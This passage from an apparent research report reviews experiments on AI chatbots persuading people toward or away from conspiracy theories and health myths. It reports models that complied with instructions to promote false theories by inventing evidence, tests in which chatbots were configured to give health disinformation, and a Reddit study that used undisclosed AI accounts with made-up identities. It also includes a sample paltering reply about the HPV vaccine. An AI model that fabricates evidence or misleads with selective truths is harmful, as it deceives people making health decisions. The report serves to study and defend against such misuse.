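The experiments had no control group that talked about an unrelated topic. Costello and colleagues relied on earlier studies in which such conversations barely changed beliefs. Random assignment makes the total gap between the two groups trustworthy, but dividing it into a rise and a fall depends on the assumption that unrelated conversations would barely have changed beliefs here too. In the earlier COVID-19 debate experiment, for instance, the control group became 0.8 points more confident in its theories. The same drift here would change the first experiment's rise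 from 13.6 to 12.8 points, its fall from 12.1 to 12.9, and the truth advantage from −1.5 to 0.1.

### What the models did to people's beliefs

The first experiment used a version of GPT-4o without its usual safeguards, and the second used the standard version. The third added an instruction to argue truthfully. In the fourth, each participant talked to one of four newer models with their standard safeguards. In every experiment except the third, the instructions allowed the model to invent evidence for either side.

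In the table, "complied" is the share of conversations in which a model told to promote a theory tried to do so. "False claims" is the share of the model's supporting claims that were false.

| Model | Rise when arguing for | Fall when arguing against | Truth advantage | Complied | False claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o without safeguards | 13.6 | 12.1 | −1.5 | 97% | 26.5% |
| Standard GPT-4o | 11.9 | 12.9 | 1.0 | 97% | 22.8% |
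| GPT-4o told to be truthful | 4.6 | 11.0 | 6.4 | 85% | 5.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 23.2 | 17.1 | −6.1 | 97% | 40.7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 16.1 | 25.3 | 9.2 | 88% | 88.6% |
| Grok 4 | 20.9 | 18.5 | −2.4 | 94% | 82.1% |

An automated check rated 91% of the participants' theories as false and 2% as true, so strengthening belief in a theory nearly always made that belief less accurate. In the first experiment, the 95% confidence interval for the truth advantage ran from −4.0 to 1.0, so any benefit from arguing for the truth was probably small. Standard GPT-4o promoted theories as readily as the version without safeguards, so the safeguards made no clear difference.

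The average effects were about equal, but debunking produced more large changes in belief. In the first experiment, 16% of people moved at least 40 points when the model argued against their theory, compared with 7% when it argued for it. Promotion more often produced small increases in belief.

GPT-5.2 behaved differently from the other models in the fourth experiment. When told to promote a theory, it complied in only 21.4% of conversations, argued against the theory in 62.5% and refused in 15.6%. Among people assigned to hear the case for their theory, belief in it fell by 14.0 points. Only 3.6% of the model's claims were false. This shows that a capable commercial model can resist this kind of instruction. However, the result covers one set of prompts, and someone determined to misuse the model could try others.

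A higher rate of false claims did not make a model more persuasive. Gemini 3 Pro's supporting claims were false more than twice as often as Claude Opus 4.6's, yet it raised belief by less. This comparison covers only a few models, which also differed in other ways. The newer models wrote about 2,580 words per conversation, roughly twice as many as standard GPT-4o. The extra length may help explain why the newer models that complied had larger effects.

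People did not reliably notice that a model was misleading them. In the first experiment, they rated the strength of its arguments at 4.11 out of 5 when it promoted their theory and 3.84 when it challenged the theory. They also felt they had learned more from the model that promoted the theory, and rated the two as similarly unbiased. The pattern was the same in the second experiment. However, ratings were better for debunking in a pooled analysis of all four experiments, so the preference may not extend to newer models. Developers should still not treat high user ratings as evidence that a chatbot is accurate.

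People who trusted AI more changed their beliefs more in both directions, while people who used AI often changed theirs less. Age and political views were not reliably associated with how much people's beliefs changed.

### What the truth constraint changed

The third experiment tested a truth constraint by instructing the model to use only accurate and truthful arguments when persuading. Belief rose by 4.6 points under this constraint, about 62% less than the 11.9-point rise with standard GPT-4o. Debunking lowered belief by 11.0 points, which did not differ clearly from the 12.9-point drop in the second experiment.

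The constraint reduced promotion in two ways. GPT-4o failed to promote the theory in about 15% of conversations, often because it ended up arguing against the theory as it set out the facts. Belief fell by 14.4 points in those conversations. The model was also less persuasive when it did comply. If *x* is the average rise in conversations where it complied, then:

0.852 × *x* − 0.148 × 14.4 = 4.55, so *x* ≈ 7.8

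Weaker arguments would therefore account for about 4.1 points of the drop, and failures to comply for about 3.3. Costello and colleagues attribute the drop largely to the failures to comply, but this rough calculation suggests that weaker arguments mattered at least as much.

The comparison between standard and constrained GPT-4o was not randomised, because the researchers recruited the two groups separately. Participants averaged about 59 years old in the second experiment and 48 in the third. The researchers also did not preregister the third experiment. A difference between the samples probably does not explain the result, since debunking worked about equally well in both. The comparison between 4.6 and 11.0 within the third experiment was randomised.

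Developers of rebuttals lose very little by adding a truth constraint, but if it is only an instruction, someone who wants to mislead people can leave it out. To stop that person, the constraint would have to be built into the model or into a service that users cannot change. GPT-5.2 behaves as if it has a built-in constraint, though the experiment does not show how OpenAI produced this behaviour.

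### Misleading people with true statements

Constrained GPT-4o made mostly accurate claims but still raised belief in conspiracy theories, so it could mislead people with true statements (paltering). Costello and colleagues separately analyzed the most accurate quarter of conversations in each of the first three experiments. In these conversations, models told to promote a theory still raised belief by 10.7, 11.5 and 5.1 points. The researchers chose this analysis after seeing the data, and the most accurate conversations could have differed in other ways, but the result shows that the models could raise belief without frequent lies.

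A paltering reply about the HPV vaccine might read:

> A peer-reviewed US study found that about 35% of vaccinated women had ever been pregnant, compared with about 61% of unvaccinated women. Cochrane's reviewers say only that the vaccine "probably" does not raise the risk of infertility. The companies that sell it make money from every dose.

The first two statements are accurate, and the third reasonably describes a commercial product. A system that checks each statement separately could approve the whole reply. But the reply omits that the study was retracted and makes Cochrane's normal scientific caution sound like an admission. Together, the statements suggest that the vaccine causes infertility and that somebody is hiding it, though neither claim appears in the reply.

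As with a misleading headline, a checker can catch this by testing the implied conclusion as another sub-claim. It can also look for an omitted fact that would change that conclusion, such as the retraction. Both checks require judgement about what a text implies, so they are harder to automate than checking a number against its source. Rebuttals should get the same checks, because a reply that cited only reassuring studies and left out a known side effect would also be paltering, even if its conclusion about infertility were correct.

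False explanations can also mislead people outside a conversation. Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024), in *Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing than honest AI*, showed 1,192 Americans news headlines or trivia statements. Participants rated how true each one was, saw an AI system's honest or deceptive verdict, and could then change their rating. Some also saw an explanation of the verdict written by GPT-3, a much older model. Deceptive explanations changed beliefs more than honest ones, and increased belief in false headlines more than a deceptive verdict alone.

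Part of this difference may arise because people already accepted many true statements and rejected many false ones, which left honest explanations less room to change their ratings. One example also appears to be mislabeled. It marks "The black box in a plane is black" as true and an explanation that the box is bright orange as deceptive, but flight recorders are orange. The most useful result for designers is that people found deceptive explanations less credible when the stated reason did not support the verdict. This suggests that pointing out a faulty step can help people resist a misleading argument.

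### Whether a correction undoes the harm

In the first conspiracy experiment, the correction lowered belief by 19.2 points. People who had heard the case for their theory ended up 5.8 points below where they started. In the second experiment, the correction lowered belief by 15.4 points, leaving it 3.2 points below the starting level. One participant began 49% confident that the government was spraying chemicals from planes to control behaviour. The participant's confidence rose to 99% after GPT-4o supplied invented evidence, then fell to 10% after the correction.

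The misleading conversation may still have had a lasting effect, even though people who were then corrected ended below their starting level. In the first experiment, people who heard only the case against their theory finished about 12 points below their starting level, twice as far as those whom the model misled and then corrected. The conversations differed in more than their order, so this comparison doesn't cleanly measure lasting harm, but being misled first was clearly no better than hearing an honest argument from the start.

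The corrections also had advantages that a public health agency would lack. They came immediately, and the researchers had first warned participants that they had probably heard false claims. The correcting model had the full transcript and the misleading model's instructions, so it could answer each falsehood directly. A parent who hears a false claim from a chatbot may not see a correction for months, if ever, and any correction will probably not address everything the chatbot told them.

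A less complete correction had a smaller effect in *Countering AI-generated misinformation with pre-emptive source discreditation and debunking*, which describes two experiments with 1,223 participants in total. The researchers used economics instead of health to avoid exposing people to more dangerous falsehoods. In the second experiment, ChatGPT wrote arguments for tax cuts that included invented experts and statistics. A 77-word correction reduced people's reliance on these arguments (*d* = 0.36), but they still relied on them more than a control group did.

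Reliance fell to a level that the researchers could not distinguish from the control group's only when readers received both a warning about AI beforehand and a correction afterwards. In the first experiment, ChatGPT's standard notice that it can make mistakes had no detectable effect. The notice did not identify any error in the text, so it gave readers little reason to doubt a particular claim.

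### What people would share

False beliefs cause more harm when people pass them on. In the fourth conspiracy experiment, participants wrote a mock social media post about their theory before and after the conversation, and rated how likely they would be to share it. Those who gave a rating above 50 counted as willing to share.

Debunking changed people's willingness to post much more than promotion did. After a model argued against their theory, the share of people willing to post in its favour fell by 23.9 percentage points, and the share willing to post against it rose by 22.2 points. Among people assigned to hear the case for their theory, the share willing to post in its favour rose by 8.8 points with Claude Opus 4.6, 8.5 with Grok 4 and 4.1 with Gemini 3 Pro, but all three increases could be due to chance. With GPT-5.2, which mostly argued against the theories instead, the share fell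 by 20.8 points.

The size of this advantage depends on which conversations are counted. In those where the model complied, debunking changed posting about three times as much as promotion did. Costello and colleagues report a ratio of 28 across all conversations, but GPT-5.2's failures to comply inflated that ratio by pulling the effect of promotion close to zero. The smaller ratio better describes what happens when a model follows instructions to mislead people.

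People may be more cautious in public because sharing something false can damage their reputation. The advantage of debunking also appeared among people whose private beliefs had not moved in the model's direction, so changes in belief cannot fully explain it.

The posts were mock-ups that nobody published. Earlier studies suggest that people's stated willingness to share is a useful guide to what they share on social media, but the two can differ. The participants also started out unsure, so they may not resemble people who already post misinformation regularly. Someone who runs automated accounts can also spread false claims without persuading any reader to share them.

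### How far the results apply to health

The conspiracy experiments covered theories ranging from the Kennedy assassination to a laboratory origin for COVID-19, and the main results do not report medical claims separately. The gap in belief change between people who heard opposite sides was 38.7 points for the theory that 9/11 was an "inside job" but 18.3 for a cover-up at Area 51, so a test on vaccines could give quite different results.

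The experiments also do not show whether a model could persuade a firm sceptic, or how long a false belief would last if nobody corrected it. The researchers corrected everyone they had tried to mislead, which was necessary but ruled out a long follow-up. Newer models have since replaced all the ones they tested, so the differences they found between companies' models are out of date.

Health studies give a rough estimate of the harm from reading misinformation, whoever wrote it. Schmid and Bauer (2026), in *Impact of Exposure to Health Misinformation on Belief in Health Misinformation*, combined 31 results from 14 studies with 18,115 participants. Exposure increased belief by 0.24 standard deviations compared with a neutral control (95% confidence interval 0.10 to 0.38). On a 100-point scale with a standard deviation of 25 points, this would be a rise of about 6 points.

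The effect appeared to depend on length. Longer pieces of misinformation increased belief by 0.41 standard deviations, while short statements increased it by 0.06, which could be due to chance. The HPV post is a short statement, so reading it once might have little effect, whereas an article or conversation that built a case around DeLong's paper could have more. Length was not randomly assigned across these studies, so the longer texts may have differed in other ways. The finding is still concerning because language models make long, detailed arguments easy to produce.

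There is less evidence about what people do after reading misinformation. Schmid, Altay and Scherer reviewed 64 trials with 37,552 participants and found that exposure can damage knowledge, attitudes and intentions, but none of the trials directly measured its effect on behaviour such as vaccination. Researchers have instead estimated this effect with mathematical models of whole populations. *Health Misinformation and Online Health Information*, a set of research notes, describes a 2026 estimate by Bollenbacher that anti-vaccine tweets caused roughly 14,000 people to refuse vaccines. This figure depends on the model's assumptions about how tweets affect readers.

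Some newer tests directly cover harmful uses of AI in health. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) compared AI manipulation in health, finance and public policy, and found it least effective in health. Participants in the baseline condition read cards with information. The health cards, which the researchers presented as reviews from focus groups, appeared to be unusually persuasive, and this may explain why the model had less of an advantage there. The researchers advise testing each subject separately, because a model's results in one may not carry over to another.

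A chatbot's style can also make false health advice seem more credible. McVerry (2026), in *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find*, describes an experiment in which 477 people thought they were testing a new AI health assistant. Each chose a sample question and received a false answer, such as that ginger could treat cancer better than chemotherapy. People who got a more conversational version found the information more credible. The experiment had no group that received accurate answers, so it cannot show whether a conversational style increases the credibility of false answers more than that of accurate ones.

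This does not necessarily contradict the HPV trial, in which a conversational chatbot did worse than one using its default style. The conversational chatbot could write at most three sentences per message, so it had less room for evidence, and the trial measured intention to vaccinate, not credibility. A friendly tone may make a message easier to trust but not make up for missing information.

The ginger experiment also tested ways to help users check the answers. Some saw a small warning icon, some could click a button to verify the answer, and others had to click it. Trust fell only among people who clicked the button, as nearly half of those with a choice did. Those who chose to check may already have been more suspicious, so checking may not have caused their lower trust. The icon alone did not help, much like ChatGPT's notice in the economics experiment.

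A direct reversal test on the HPV claim would raise an ethical problem because researchers would have to try to convince some people that a useful vaccine causes infertility. They could reduce the risk by recruiting adults who have no vaccination decision to make or using a less dangerous health myth, and by correcting the false claim for everyone before they left. They would also need about 1,700 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a two-point truth advantage, if beliefs varied as much as in the first conspiracy experiment.

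### Why conversations persuade people

Models' ability to supply many relevant claims very quickly may make them good at both correcting and misleading people. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) tested this on a much larger scale in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, with 76,977 British adults, 19 models and 707 political issues. In the treatment groups, a model tried to persuade each participant of an assigned position, and the researchers compared these participants' views with those of people who had no such conversation.

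The researchers gave the models different strategies, such as telling stories or appealing to the participant's moral values. Telling the models to provide facts and evidence worked best, changing opinions by 10.6 percentage points, compared with 8.3 for a basic instruction to be persuasive. Appeals to moral values did worse than the basic instruction. Across the strategies, each additional factual claim was associated with a further 0.3 points of persuasion.

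When models made more claims, the claims were often less accurate. When the March 2025 version of GPT-4o was told to focus on information, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other strategies. For the combination of model, training and instructions estimated to be most persuasive, 29.7% of claims were inaccurate, compared with 16.0% on average. A developer who optimizes a rebuttal system only for how much it changes beliefs could therefore make it less accurate without noticing.

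The false claims did not seem to cause the extra persuasion. When the researchers told one model to use invented information, its share of inaccurate claims rose by 2.5 percentage points, but it did not become more persuasive. Such a small increase makes this a weak test, though the result fits the conspiracy experiments, where the model with the most false claims was not the most persuasive.

Political questions usually have real arguments on both sides, so a model can find accurate evidence for either. False conspiracy theories have much less accurate evidence to support them, which is one likely reason a truth constraint weakened promotion so much in the conspiracy experiments. Many false health claims also have little accurate evidence behind them, but a misleading model can find more when a claim is based on a real study, such as DeLong's.

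Conversations changed political views 41% to 52% more than a single 200-word message from the same model did. One month later, 36% to 42% of GPT-4o's immediate effect remained. Nobody has shown that false health beliefs last as well as these opinions, but if they do, the harm could continue long after the conversation.

A single message can have no persuasive effect. Dalmiere, Marchand and colleagues (2026), in *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion*, had 835 Americans read texts on ten political issues. The texts personalised by GPT-4 changed opinions no more than a neutral text did (*d* = −0.01). Health messages may work differently, since the earlier bowel cancer trial found no clear difference between a single message and a conversation. People may know less about a screening test than about a familiar political argument, so they may have more to learn from one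 text.

Larger models also tended to be more persuasive, but Hackenburg and colleagues made a small open model about as persuasive as a version of GPT-4o by training a second model to choose between its possible replies. Someone who wanted to spread misinformation might therefore not need a leading company's model, and safeguards on those models would not stop a person using a different one.

### Which parts of a rebuttal system could help a liar

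Researchers have tested some parts of a rebuttal system for misuse, but for others the risk is only an inference from related experiments. Tests of whether models refuse to write health disinformation don't show which parts of a system make false claims more convincing.

| Part of the system | How it could help spread a false claim | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Labelling the concern behind a post | Shows which worry to reinforce | Inferred |
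| Finding the faulty step in an argument | Shows which weakness to hide | Inferred from tests of people's reactions to faulty explanations |
| Retrieving documents | Supplies true facts to present misleadingly | Inferred, though tests show that mostly accurate arguments can mislead |
| Tailoring to identity | Makes a false message appeal to a particular group | Tested, with small effects in politics and uncertain ones for false headlines |
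| Conversation | Lets the model answer doubts as they arise | Tested on conspiracy theories, with similar effects in both directions |
| Limiting the model to accurate claims | Offers a liar little, and weakens promotion | Tested on conspiracy theories with GPT-4o |

Analysing a claim can help people spread it as well as correct it. Someone promoting the HPV post could use the "side effects" and "pharma" labels to decide what to emphasise. Reconstructing the missing premise mainly helps someone correcting the claim, because it exposes the error, but a dishonest writer could still use the analysis to find and disguise the most obvious gap. None of these experiments measured how much that would help.

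The effect of retrieval depends on which documents the model can search and what it is instructed to find. Including retraction notices and systematic reviews makes an honest reply more likely. But the same search tool could be used to find every study that appears to link a vaccine to harm and leave out the studies that explain the apparent link. Retrieval could therefore make the individual sentences in misinformation more accurate and the misinformation as a whole harder to challenge.

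Tailoring messages to readers' identities seems to increase persuasion less than many people fear. Hackenburg and colleagues found that personalisation added only 0.43 percentage points to political persuasion on average. Gabriel and colleagues report a more worrying result in *Generative AI in the era of 'alternative facts'*, the early version of *MisinfoEval*. GPT-4 wrote false headlines for particular demographic groups, including claims that vaccines cause autism and that governments created HIV or COVID-19. The more closely readers matched the group a headline targeted, the worse they were at recognising it as false.

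Overall, however, people judged 35.8% of these headlines correctly, slightly more than the 32.3% for misinformation written by humans. They labelled real news correctly 82.3% of the time, so they tended to accept headlines of every kind. The paper gives strong statistical evidence of a link with demographic matching but does not state how large the link was. It also reports no comparison with generic headlines from GPT-4, so it cannot show how much difference personalisation made. Some groups may already have been more inclined to believe the theories in the headlines GPT-4 generated for them.

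Tailoring to a stated concern is probably riskier than tailoring to identity, because the concern indicates which argument to make. In the conspiracy experiments, each conversation began with the participant's description of the theory, whether the model argued for or against it. The researchers did not test a version without this description, so its effect is unknown.

Accuracy checks are the part of the system that most clearly favours the truth, but how well they work depends on what the checker compares. Gabriel and colleagues gave GPT-4 the correct verdict on each of 373 headlines and asked it to explain why the headline was true or false. A human reviewer judged the reasoning faulty in 24% of the explanations. A checker therefore needs to examine the reasoning as well as the verdict and the individual claims.

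## Deciding what to build, disclose and release

A truth constraint protects people only while the model's operator keeps it in place. A health agency can build one into its own chatbot but can't control anyone else's. Companies that provide models can refuse to help people who want to mislead, and research groups can choose which of their tools to release.

### How well public chatbots refuse

*Current safeguards, risk mitigation, and transparency measures of large language models* (Menz, Kuderer and colleagues, 2024) tested whether chatbots would write blog posts claiming that sunscreen causes skin cancer or that an alkaline diet cures cancer. Across two rounds of tests in late 2023, ChatGPT, Google's Bard and Meta's Llama 2 refused 7 of 150 requests, while Claude 2 refused all 130 of its requests. Microsoft's Copilot refused every request in the first round but not in the second, 12 weeks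 later. The researchers reported the problems to the developers, who did not respond.

*Assessing the System-Instruction Vulnerabilities of Large Language Models* (Modi, Menz and colleagues, 2025) later tested whole chatbots instead of single articles. The researchers set up five models to give false answers to health questions. GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Llama 3.2 and Grok Beta each gave disinformation in all 20 of their answers, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet did so in 8 of 20. Baydili and colleagues point out that these rates apply to the versions and instructions tested, and that a parent who asks an ordinary question would not see errors this often.

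The researchers also searched OpenAI's public store of customised chatbots for any that seemed to give disinformation. *AI Chatbot Safeguards Fail to Stop Health Disinformation* reports a rate of 97% for public chatbots in the store. Because they were looking for bad examples, the rate is probably not typical of chatbots there.

The most recent comparison, *Cross-Sectional Evaluation of Medical Disinformation Safeguards in Consumer-Facing Large Language Model Platforms* (Modi, Alex and colleagues, 2026), covers six services that anyone could use in November 2025. Each service received 30 direct and 60 indirect requests for disinformation, on six subjects. The table shows how often each service refused, corrected the false claim or added a clear disclaimer.

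| Service and model | Direct requests resisted | Indirect requests resisted |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT (GPT-5.1) | 100% | 100% |
| Claude (Sonnet 4.5) | 100% | 100% |
| Gemini (3.0 Pro) | 100% | 3% |
| Copilot (GPT-5) | 53% | 23% |
| Meta AI (Llama 4) | 53% | 13% |
| Grok (Grok 4) | 37% | 42% |

Tested only with direct requests, Gemini would have seemed as safe as ChatGPT. Even a perfect score on 90 requests is compatible with a failure rate of about 3% if the requests were independent, and the rate could be higher on other subjects. Counting a disclaimer as resistance also overstates the services' safety, because someone who wants to mislead people can delete it.

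In September 2023, ChatGPT and Copilot both used GPT-4, yet ChatGPT wrote all 40 requested articles and Copilot wrote none. Two years later, the results had reversed. Refusal therefore depends on the service built around a model as well as the model itself, and a company can weaken its safeguards without announcing a change. Modi and colleagues say Copilot's safeguards have declined since 2023, though the failure in December 2023 suggests the decline began within months of the first test.

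Newer models have replaced several of those in the table. Nan cautions that results from older models may overstate the failures of newer ones, but adds that safeguards still vary between models and uses. An agency should test the exact service it plans to buy and retest it after each update.

Safeguards can also block useful answers. *Safety-Filter Fallback on Consumer Health Questions* describes how Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026, passed requests to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, when its filters linked them to biology, chemistry or cybersecurity. If a filter like this wrongly flagged a parent's question about a virus, a model the agency had never tested might answer it. Rebuttals are especially easy to block by mistake because a good one usually repeats the false claim.

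### What open-weight models change

The developer of an open-weight model publishes its weights, the numbers that determine how the model behaves, so that anyone can download and run it. Whoever runs it writes all its instructions and can train it further so that it stops refusing requests. The developer cannot see how people use their copies or cut off their access.

*Evaluating DeepSeek in Real-World Clinical Scenarios on Performance and Safeguards* found that even unmodified, two open-weight models, DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1, produced nearly all the medical disinformation the researchers requested. An OpenAI model used through Copilot refused the most requests of any model compared, but only 15 of 50. Many Chinese hospitals were already using DeepSeek in clinical work.

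Honest users have good reasons to want open weights. A health department can run the model on its own computers, so parents' questions never reach a company. The model also stays the same until the department changes it, and researchers can repeat an experiment years later.

Safeguards on commercial services are still useful when open-weight models are available. Refusals stop people who will not bother to set up their own model, and a company can close the accounts of those who keep trying. But an agency should assume that a determined person can get a capable model without safeguards. None of these tests measured how many people would go to that trouble.

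### What a research group should release

A new method is best compared with what a person could already do using a public model. Even GPT-3, now very old, could write convincing short posts. Baydili and colleagues describe an experiment by Spitale and colleagues in which 697 people rated false tweets by GPT-3 as true more often than false tweets by humans. Withholding another prompt for writing short messages would therefore protect few people.

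The judgements in this table are inferences from the earlier experiments, none of which compared misusers who had a given item with misusers who did not.

| Item | What it adds for someone spreading falsehoods | What honest users gain | Reasonable default |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts for accurate rebuttals | Little, because similar prompts are easy to write | They can repeat the experiment | Publish |
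| False claims paired with rebuttals | Some, because the pairs could also train a model to argue back | They can train and check small models | Publish without usernames |
| A model trained to be persuasive, or to pick the most persuasive reply | Probably the most, because it works for either side and saves the cost of training | They can verify the result | Share with vetted researchers |
| Profiles linking real people to their concerns | A list of whom to target and how | Little that group averages would not provide | Withhold |

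Openness lets other researchers find mistakes. In the HPV brochure trial, the chatbot's estimated advantage shrank with a new sample. An outside team can attempt that kind of check only if it knows the chatbot's instructions. Publication also puts pressure on companies, which matters when they ignore private reports.

The strongest reason to withhold a persuasive model is that a group can always release it later but cannot recall it once thousands of people have downloaded it. Vetting researchers before giving them access has its own drawbacks, because somebody has to decide who qualifies, and large universities tend to get approval more easily than small charities or independent critics.

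Even researchers who study misuse face hard choices about what to disclose. In their safeguard test, Modi and colleagues reused the requests from 2023, which let them compare results over time, and published the full set. Other teams can now repeat the test, but developers could also train a model to refuse those exact requests without fixing the underlying weakness. Researchers could avoid this by publishing a sample of their requests and keeping the rest for later tests.

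I would treat withholding a persuasive model as a temporary defence, since a capable team can train its own. Withholding mainly delays misuse and keeps it from becoming effortless. That justifies keeping the model back when other researchers can still get access, but it doesn't justify hiding the prompts and results.

### Whether to tell readers that a machine is writing

In the COVID-19 debate experiment, Claude's replies were nearly twice as effective when people thought a human had written them. A health agency could therefore be tempted to give its chatbot a human name without disclosing that it is an AI.

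The case for concealing that an AI wrote a reply is that the arguments are the same whoever writes them. An accurate reply gives readers who believe it a truer view of the vaccine, and an AI label may only lead people to dismiss good evidence. Without the label, more parents might protect their daughters from cancer by having them vaccinated.

The objection from autonomy is that people use the source of a message to decide how far to trust it, and concealment prevents them from doing so. Few parents can check every claim about fertility, so they need to know whether they are talking to a nurse with professional duties or to software that could argue the opposite case just as fluently. Some wariness of software is therefore reasonable. The gain from concealment may also fade, or fail to lead to more vaccinations. If the deception came out, parents who already distrusted health officials would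 have a new, justified reason for distrust.

Telling people that they are talking to a machine is different from getting their consent to take part in an experiment. University of Zurich researchers did neither in a study on Reddit. From November 2024 to March 2025, they ran AI-controlled accounts on r/changemyview, a forum where people post an opinion and invite others to challenge it. The accounts posted more than 1,700 comments without disclosing that a model had written them, which broke the forum's rules. Some claimed invented identities, including a rape survivor and a trauma counsellor. For some replies, another model guessed the recipient's age, gender, ethnicity and politics from their earlier posts.

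The forum's moderators made the experiment public in April 2025, after the researchers told them about it. A draft paper reported that the AI comments changed people's minds three to six times as often as human comments. That comparison was not randomised, and personalised comments did barely better than generic ones. After users complained and Reddit threatened legal action, the researchers decided not to publish the results.

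The researchers argued that people behave differently when they know they are in an experiment, and that society needs to know what hidden AI accounts can do. Both points have some merit, but the forum's users had agreed to hear arguments from other people, not to let a university profile them, and the invented identities were also deceptive. OpenAI had already tested models on posts from the same forum by showing the replies to paid evaluators instead of posting them. This method gives weaker evidence about how people naturally behave, but it deceives nobody on the forum.

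### What EU law now requires

The European Union's AI Act has required disclosure in many of these situations since 2 August 2026. According to the European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*, providers must tell people at the start of the first interaction that they are dealing with an AI system, unless this is obvious. A public authority counts as a provider if it has a chatbot developed and runs it under its own name. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover.

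Providers must also mark AI-generated text in a form that software can detect. The last grace period for this duty, which covered systems already on the market, ended on 2 December 2026. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* amended the Act in July 2026, so older summaries of the deadlines may be out of date.

A separate rule requires organisations to label AI-generated text that they publish to inform the public about matters such as public health. The text is exempt if a person or organisation takes legal responsibility for publishing it and either someone with relevant knowledge has reviewed its substance or an editor has controlled it. Checking the spelling is not enough. If a nurse approves both versions of the HPV reply and the department takes legal responsibility for them, it can publish them on its website without the label. The exemption would probably no longer apply if the system then rewrote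 them for each reader, because nobody would have reviewed the new text.

The European Commission's *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of AI systems* (2026) help with less obvious cases. Stephenson Harwood's *EU AI Act Update* notes that they are not binding, but the Commission intends them to shape how national authorities enforce the rules.

| Situation | Does the disclosure duty apply? |
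|---|---|
| A public health chatbot talks to parents | Yes |
| An automated account replies to people on social media | Yes |
| A nurse uses AI to draft a reply, reviews it properly and sends it herself | No, because the nurse is the one talking to the parent |
| A parent uses a chatbot to write a personal Facebook post | No, because the Act exempts personal, non-professional users |
| A group releases a dataset of rebuttals | No, because a dataset alone is not an AI system |
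| A group releases a complete open-source chatbot | Yes |

The rules are looser for research. For example, researchers testing whether people can tell an AI voice from a human one do not have to disclose the AI (European Commission, 2026). This exclusion covers systems developed and used solely for scientific research, and research ethics and data protection law still apply. It is unclear how the exclusion would apply to an experiment like the Zurich one, which used general-purpose models on a public forum. A research group that wants to conceal an AI should therefore not treat the exclusion as permission.

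### Rules on manipulation

Some persuasion is unlawful even with disclosure. Since February 2025, the AI Act has banned systems that use deceptive or purposefully manipulative techniques to distort people's behaviour in ways that cause, or are reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. A chatbot that tells parents it is an AI could still break this rule by using invented evidence to frighten them into refusing a useful vaccine.

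In July 2025, the EU published a voluntary code of practice for companies that build general-purpose AI models. Its safety chapter lists four risks that makers of the most capable models should assess: harmful manipulation, weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control. The code covers manipulation that targets large populations or people who make high-stakes decisions, which might include a campaign against vaccination but would not include a single misleading answer.

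AI companies address persuasion in different parts of their rules. Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to its Frontier Safety Framework in September 2025, as a capability to test for in its models. OpenAI, by contrast, removed persuasion from the risks tracked under its Preparedness Framework in April 2025 and left it to its usage rules and guidance on model behaviour. In its constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, Anthropic tells the model not to influence people by exploiting psychological weaknesses or bypassing their reason. Anthropic also treats writing a persuasive essay on request as different from lying, so whether Claude should write one depends on the harm the essay could do.

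Testing before release can show a company early on that a model is persuasive, but not whether people will use it for rebuttals or for falsehoods. Usage rules can allow the first and forbid the second, but the company has to notice misuse before it can enforce them. A company needs both, and reversal tests on health claims would connect them by showing whether the model is more persuasive when it argues for the truth. Companies often revise their testing and usage policies, so an agency should read the current versions before it signs a contract.

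### A health department's HPV chatbot

Suppose a health department in an EU country already has a good HPV leaflet and is considering a chatbot for parents. It could make its decisions in this order.

1. **Find a job that the leaflet cannot do.** The trials give little reason to expect a chatbot to persuade parents better than a leaflet. The Chinese school trial gives more reason to expect it to help willing parents book. The department should build the chatbot to answer questions the leaflet leaves out and to find appointments. If local clinics have no appointments, it should spend the money on those first.

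2. **Test the service with the questions parents ask.** A parent might write, "My daughter has had the HPV vaccine. How soon should she freeze her eggs?" A good reply would explain that the vaccine probably does not raise the risk of infertility and is no reason to freeze eggs. In *MedRedFlag* (2026), GPT-5 addressed a false assumption in 88 of 100 patients' questions but still gave the information requested in 73. In at least 61 cases, then, it did both, which here would mean correcting the myth and then suggesting a date. Claude Opus 4.5 went along with the assumption less often, in 60 cases, but addressed it in only 78. The department should fail any reply that does this, however good the correction.

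3. **Add false claims to ordinary questions.** Zhao and Yang (2026), in *Evaluating LLM Robustness Under Domain-Specific Prompt Perturbations in Public Health Applications*, found that this lowered models' accuracy by 7.2 percentage points on average, even when the prompt labelled the claims as unsupported. Putting questions into everyday language lowered it by only 1.4 points. The department should therefore spend more of its testing on myths than on informal wording.

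4. **Limit what the chatbot knows and does.** It should write from a list of checked facts, ask about the parent's concern and offer a plain version. It has no need for the parent's politics or personality. Questions about a particular child's symptoms should go to a nurse. An American department would have a further reason for this limit, because Nan notes that US regulators treat some AI systems intended to diagnose, treat or prevent disease as medical devices.

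5. **Disclose the AI in the first message.** The message could read, "I'm an AI system run by the health department, and I can make mistakes. You can ask to speak to a nurse at any time." The chatbot should not have a human name or a photograph of a doctor.

6. **Keep records and give parents a way to report errors.** Menczer (2026), in *The Invisible Risks of AI-Generated Health Information*, argues that when AI health advice causes harm, no record exists outside the platform and users have no channel for reporting it. If 4% of conversations contained an inaccurate claim, as the earlier calculation suggested, 10,000 conversations would include about 400 with an error. The department should keep transcripts for a limited time, remove names, have a clinician review a random sample and contact parents who agreed to follow-up if an error could affect their decision.

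7. **Publish what others need to check the chatbot.** This includes its instructions, the list of facts, the test results and a log of corrected errors. The department should keep parents' conversations private, since even without names they could reveal who a family is and what it fears.

8. **Decide in advance when to switch it off.** A dangerous answer should stop the service until staff have found the cause, and so should an unexplained change in its answers to a fixed set of daily questions, including one caused by a disputed official source. The department should also randomly send some parents the chatbot and others the leaflet, with the same reminders and booking link. If the chatbot group has no more vaccinations once families have had time to get appointments, and staff cannot point to another benefit worth the cost, the department should close the chatbot and keep the leaflet.
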